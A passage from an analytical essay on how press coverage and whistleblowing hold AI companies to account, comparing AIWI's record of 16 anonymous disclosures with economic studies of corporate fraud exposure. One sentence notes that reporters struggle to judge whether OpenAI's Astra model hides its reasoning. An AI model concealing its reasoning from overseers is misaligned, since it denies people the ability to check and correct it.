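Coverage of the attack also had problems. ACS reported that Altman's house had been attacked twice that weekend, counting gunfire nearby on the Sunday as the second attack. According to Platformer, OpenAI said the shooting was unrelated. The attack did not stop the scrutiny, and the Journal published its article on Altman's conflicts of interest within a week.

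### Which stories get told

The blog post *Sam Altman profile misses the mark* (2026) complained that talented reporters had spent their time on "personality quirks and office drama" instead of examining what AI will do to the economy and society. This is too harsh on the profile, which also established that OpenAI's law firm had never written a report on Altman's dismissal. Altman's character also matters more than most executives' because the law leaves so many decisions to him. But the complaint is fair about the press as a whole. Altman is famous, and a story about whether he lied is easier to explain than one about how a sovereign wealth fund joins a funding round.

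The harder subjects take skills and time that few newsrooms have. Farrow and Marantz worked on one profile for a year and a half. A reporter trying to judge whether OpenAI's Astra model hides its reasoning needs to understand how such models work and find someone allowed to explain Astra. Some of the most specific figures on Emirati money in OpenAI's latest funding round appeared on a Chinese-language business site, where few American readers would have seen them.

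Specialists fill some of these gaps. Rijo, who went through the 33 exhibits attached to Anthropic's prospectus, runs a trade site about online advertising. The exhibits were public, so any newspaper could have done the same work, but finding the interest rate on Broadcom's notes meant reading hundreds of pages of contracts. Tarbell pays for reporters to learn this kind of subject. A newsroom that turns down such money to protect its independence has to fund the salary another way or go without the reporting.

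## What counts of cases and studies of other industries show

Well-known exposures are a poor guide to how often exposure works, because people mostly remember the ones that had consequences. The nearest thing to a count for AI companies is *Anonymous Sources*, by the whistleblower support group AIWI. It summarises disclosures that unnamed people made between March 2025 and February 2026, mostly to reporters. The group tracked 30 selected cases and published the 16 that it linked to AI safety, with an outcome for each. Economists have studied ordinary companies with much larger samples and better methods, though most of their work concerns fraud.

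### What followed 16 anonymous disclosures

Each of AIWI's 16 cases appears in the table once, under the strongest result the group recorded for it. The leak of Meta's chatbot rules, for example, appears only in the top row, though it also led to letters and inquiries.

| Strongest recorded result | Cases | Subjects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company changed a rule | 1 | Meta's chatbot rules on children |
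| An authority opened a case or took action | 3 | Sexual images made with xAI's Grok (two cases); Grok's extremist posts |
| Legislators asked questions | 3 | xAI's Pentagon contract; the reported use of Grok to monitor federal staff; OpenAI's shorter safety tests |
| Publicity only | 9 | Altman's ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund; OpenAI's tool for finding leakers; its subpoenas to critics; its research on job losses; the closure of its Mission Alignment team; delays at Stargate; Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon; departures of xAI's founders; problems with Meta's Llama 4 model |

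A few of these placements are debatable. AIWI writes that the Pentagon story shaped OpenAI's and Google's decisions about defence work, and that Meta hired a new AI chief and reorganised its AI division after the Llama story. It doesn't name a rule that changed in either case. Counting both as company changes would raise the top row to three and lower the bottom row to seven. For OpenAI's safety tests, AIWI records only "congressional scrutiny", without naming a letter or a hearing.

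Only the Startup Fund case is mainly about a leader's outside dealings. Two others raise possible conflicts of interest for Elon Musk. One concerns xAI's Pentagon contract, and the other concerns a Reuters report that his government cost-cutting office was using Grok to scan federal employees' messages for hostility to Trump or Musk. Senator Jeanne Shaheen demanded that Musk certify he gained nothing personally from government data. Managers at the Environmental Protection Agency had reportedly warned staff about the monitoring, but the agency denied the claims.

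AIWI recorded no rule change or official investigation resulting from any of those three cases. Three cases are too few to show that private interests are harder to police than products. AIWI also chose the 16 cases for their connection to safety, so it probably left out most stories about executives' money.

### Why the list can't give a success rate

Leaks may change a company's rules more or less often than the one in 16 counted here. AIWI began with more than 70 known whistleblowing cases and had published 22 by March 2026, 16 of them anonymous and six with named whistleblowers. The cases exclude tips that no reporter used, which makes disclosure look more effective than it is. They also exclude warnings that managers acted on before anyone contacted the press, which makes it look less effective.

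AIWI also compares its 16 anonymous cases from one year with its six named cases from nearly a decade and concludes that anonymous reporting has become far more common. That may be true, but the comparison can't show it, because AIWI decided how many of each kind to publish.

When AIWI announced the collection, it asked readers to share it with people inside AI companies, so that they could see what others had achieved and lost by speaking up. It did not ask the companies to check the accounts. AIWI reports that all six named cases had some "company impact", but its definition includes greater public or regulatory scrutiny, so almost any case famous enough to make the list would qualify. The summary also gives slightly wrong counts of the anonymous cases, with six for OpenAI and five for xAI, whereas the list contains seven and six.

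It is harder to show that a story caused what followed. AIWI's entry for what each story led to often lists whatever happened next. Under a February 2026 Washington Post story about Grok and sexual images, it notes that French police raided xAI's offices days later. But it also credits a September 2025 Business Insider story with triggering a criminal investigation in France. If that is right, the investigation was already months old when the Post published, and police usually need more than a few days to plan a raid. Investigators may not have needed either story, since people were posting Grok's images publicly on X.

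OpenAI removed Altman as owner of its Startup Fund about a year before the Wall Street Journal story on AIWI's list appeared in March 2025, so the story can't have caused the removal.

AIWI credits Daniel Kokotajlo and the Right to Warn letter in its findings with significantly influencing California's SB 53, but concedes in its announcement that the direct link is unknown. Lawmakers could have been influenced by reading about his case, or they could already have been drafting the same clause. Dated drafts and legislators' emails would help show which explanation is right.

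Meta's rulebook is the strongest case for a causal link, because no new law or public outcry came between Reuters' questions and the deletion.

### Who first exposes corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, had a much better starting point because they began with the frauds instead of the whistleblowers. They took shareholder lawsuits filed against American companies between 1996 and 2004, kept those against companies with at least $750 million in assets, and removed suits that judges dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. That left 216 cases. These were alleged frauds, since nearly all such suits settle without an admission of wrongdoing.

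For each case, the researchers read about 800 news articles to find whoever first brought the problem to light. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, which had raised the alarm before Sherron Watkins, who became famous as the whistleblower. As a check, they looked at share prices around the dates they had chosen and found an average drop of about 20%.

In 152 cases, someone other than the company's own management or board exposed the fraud:

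| Who exposed it | Share of cases |
| --- | --- |
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
| The media | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| The SEC | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Private lawyers | 3% |

Financial analysts account for most of the rest. When Dyck and colleagues gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements, the media's share rose to 24%. They took this to mean that journalists focus on the biggest frauds, where a scoop helps a career most. Publicity may also have raised some settlements, which would make the cases journalists exposed look bigger.

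They credited the media with a discovery only if the story did not attribute its information to a source, named or unnamed. Under that rule, most of AIWI's 16 cases would count as disclosures by employees, because the reporters relied on insiders and said so. The press still did necessary work in those cases by checking and publishing what the insiders disclosed.

### How much the press finds for itself

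In *The Press as a Watchdog for Accounting Fraud*, Miller (2006) took 263 accounting frauds that the SEC had confirmed between 1987 and 2002 and searched nearly 8,000 publications for earlier reports. The press had alleged wrongdoing before the authorities did in 75 cases, or 29%, according to CJR's *How often does the press beat the SEC to accounting fraud stories?* (2007).

Most of those 75 stories repeated what an analyst or a lawsuit had already alleged. Reporters developed original information, mainly from non-public sources, in only about 10% of the 263 cases. Herb Greenberg, a San Francisco Chronicle columnist who wrote five of the 75 stories, uncovered one of these cases by calling the number in an advertisement for cheap computer equipment. The number belonged to a Silicon Valley company that was quietly selling off a line of business while telling the public that it was doing well.

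Share prices fell by an average of 12.6% when a story contained new information and hardly moved when it repeated old allegations. That is a reason to give less weight to the amount of coverage an AI company receives. Later articles about the same leaked memo add little to the first, though they may reach lawmakers who missed it.

Miller also found that the press favours companies that interest many readers and frauds that are cheap to investigate. He saw no sign that advertising revenue softened coverage, according to Talking Biz News' *Harvard prof*. This is mildly reassuring about newspapers that license their articles to OpenAI, although a licensing deal with one company may make a newspaper more dependent than advertising from hundreds of companies would.

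CJR pointed out a circularity in his sample. An SEC official once said that about a third of the agency's leads came from the financial press, so some of the frauds may be in the sample only because a newspaper wrote about them. That would exaggerate the press's share. The sample also leaves out false alarms and stories that the SEC wrongly ignored, so the study can't show how often reporters' accusations were right.

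### Whether coverage changes what companies do

Press coverage can expose wrongdoing without stopping it. Serious violations attract more articles and provoke stronger reactions, so a simple comparison would make coverage look effective even if it had no effect. Alexander Dyck, Natalya Volchkova and Luigi Zingales partly got around this problem by studying abuses of shareholders in Russia between 1999 and 2002.

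The Hermitage Fund, an investment firm in Russia, fed journalists stories about companies in which it owned shares. Two equally bad violations could therefore get different amounts of coverage because Hermitage had a stake in only one of the companies. *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media* (Zingales 2008) used the fund's holdings to isolate the part of the coverage that did not depend on how bad the violation was. It found that one more article in the Financial Times or the Wall Street Journal raised by five percentage points the chance that a company would reverse a violation.

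The method is good, but it doesn't fully rule out that Hermitage bought shares where it expected to win a fight, or put pressure on the same companies in other ways. The study also confirms that people with money at stake can influence which abuses the public hears about, as Musk's intermediaries tried to do with their dossiers on Altman.

Coverage worked only when a company had broken a widely accepted norm. The AI cases fit this pattern well. Almost everyone thinks a chatbot should not flirt with children, and Meta backed down before the story ran. Many people in Silicon Valley regard Gulf money as normal, and the deals went ahead. Altman's investments fall between the two, because people disapprove of self-dealing but disagree about whether recusal is enough to prevent it.

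Another way to test the effect of press scrutiny is to look at what companies do after a local newspaper closes. *When the local newspaper leaves town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) matched newspaper closures with 26,450 violations of federal rules at 10,647 facilities of listed companies between 2000 and 2017. The violations included unsafe workplaces, pollution and securities fraud. In the three years after a closure, violations at local facilities rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%.

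The first figure is small. The second suggests that the violations became more serious, or at least that regulators punished them more heavily. The researchers report that local economic conditions don't explain the effect, even though newspapers often close in places already in decline. If anything, Heese and colleagues may have underestimated the effect, because they could count only violations that an agency had caught, and agencies may catch fewer once no local reporter is looking.

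A count of exposures like AIWI's would miss this kind of influence. If an executive drops a questionable deal because a reporter might find out, there is no story to count. Fear of exposure can also do harm, as when OpenAI employees reportedly avoided writing down their doubts about Helion.

### What insiders pay and whether rewards help

In every study, a large share of insiders suffered for speaking out, though the exact rate depends on whom the researchers counted. In Dyck and colleagues' sample, 82% of the employees who gave their names (about 14 of 17) alleged that they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

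Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers in 15 industries, dating from 1978 to 2020. They found that whistleblowers faced retaliation in 57% to 67% of the cases. Speaking up damaged their careers in 43% to 57% of cases and helped their careers in 17% to 30%. The figures are ranges because the sources were sometimes unclear.

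Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample contains only people who succeeded, and mostly famous ones. Only 13% of their whistleblowers sought anonymity, while 37% of the employees in Dyck and colleagues' detailed analysis hid their identities, as did nearly all the sources on AIWI's anonymous list. These differences mostly reflect how each group found its cases.

The evidence that financial rewards encourage whistleblowing is stronger. The False Claims Act, a federal law against defrauding the government, gives people who report such fraud 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. Healthcare companies bill the government heavily, so their employees have a better chance of a reward than most employees. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. Dyck and colleagues checked whether the rewards had simply encouraged baseless claims, and found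 that weak lawsuits were less common in healthcare than elsewhere.

By contrast, they found no evidence that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protection against retaliation led more employees to come forward. Their data ended in 2004, two years after the law passed, so employees may not yet have known about it or trusted it. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that Anthropic's staff will speak more freely because the company's listing brought them under the same law.

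Beri and Baker want an AI whistleblower office to pay rewards of 10% to 30% of the penalty, as the SEC does, and suggest a higher share if penalties are too low. SB 53 offers no reward, but even 30% of its $1 million maximum penalty would give an employee only $300,000 for reporting one violation. Kokotajlo risked equity worth at least $1.7 million, and a 30% reward would match that only if the fine were about $5.7 million.

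Rewards might also displace moral motives, which Beri and Baker found in at least 87% of their cases. They describe the experimental evidence on whether rewards do this as conflicting. An office that pays for tips also has to read them, and the SEC received about 24,980 in fiscal year 2024. It gave awards to 47 people that year, though many of those awards were probably for older tips.

### How AI companies differ

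The fraud studies compare hundreds of companies, while AIWI's 16 cases involve four. Reporters write about all four constantly, so there is no comparable group of frontier AI companies that the press ignores. A researcher who wanted to measure how one story affected OpenAI would also have to separate its effect from those of a new model, a lawsuit and a funding round in the same month.

Private companies lack some of the people who expose fraud at public ones. Short sellers and analysts together accounted for roughly 28% of the cases in Dyck and colleagues' table. Short sellers can't easily bet against a company whose shares don't trade, and analysts have little reason to study it and few financial accounts to read. OpenAI still has auditors and investors, but exposing fraud there depends more on employees and reporters. A damaging story also can't make its share price fall 12.6% the next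 morning. Anthropic has faced pressure from short sellers and analysts, and from the risk of a fall in its share price, only since November 2026.

Equity gives employees a stronger financial reason to stay silent. In the older cases, an employee mainly risked a salary, but someone at a private AI company may risk most of her wealth, as Kokotajlo did. Beri and Baker add that the industry is small and close-knit, so a whistleblower may lose friends and future colleagues as well as a job.

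The finding most likely to apply to AI is that access to information matters. Dyck and colleagues estimated that people without inside information were 15 percentage points less likely to be the ones who exposed a fraud. The gap should be at least as large for AI. LawAI argues that the people who built a model are often the only ones who know enough to identify its risks. An outside accountant can learn a lot from a company's published accounts, but no public document shows how an unreleased model behaved in tests.

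The largest difference is that many AI dangers aren't fraud. Dyck and colleagues started from lawsuits that weren't dismissed, and Miller started from SEC cases, so both had at least rough confirmation that something had gone wrong. Nobody issues a comparable ruling that a model was too dangerous to release. If a company delays a model after a leak and no disaster follows, the leak may have prevented one or the model may have been safe all along.

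Without a clear violation, it is also harder to decide which warnings deserve protection or a reward. In its comments on a draft state report, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), LawAI opposed protecting employees only when a company had broken its own policies. A company could avoid such a law by having fewer policies. If rewards are based on fines, an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law gets no reward.

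The companies could supply some of the missing evidence. Large developers should have records from the internal channels that SB 53 requires, showing how many concerns employees raised and what managers did about them. Published totals would include warnings that never reached a reporter and problems that a company fixed without outside pressure.
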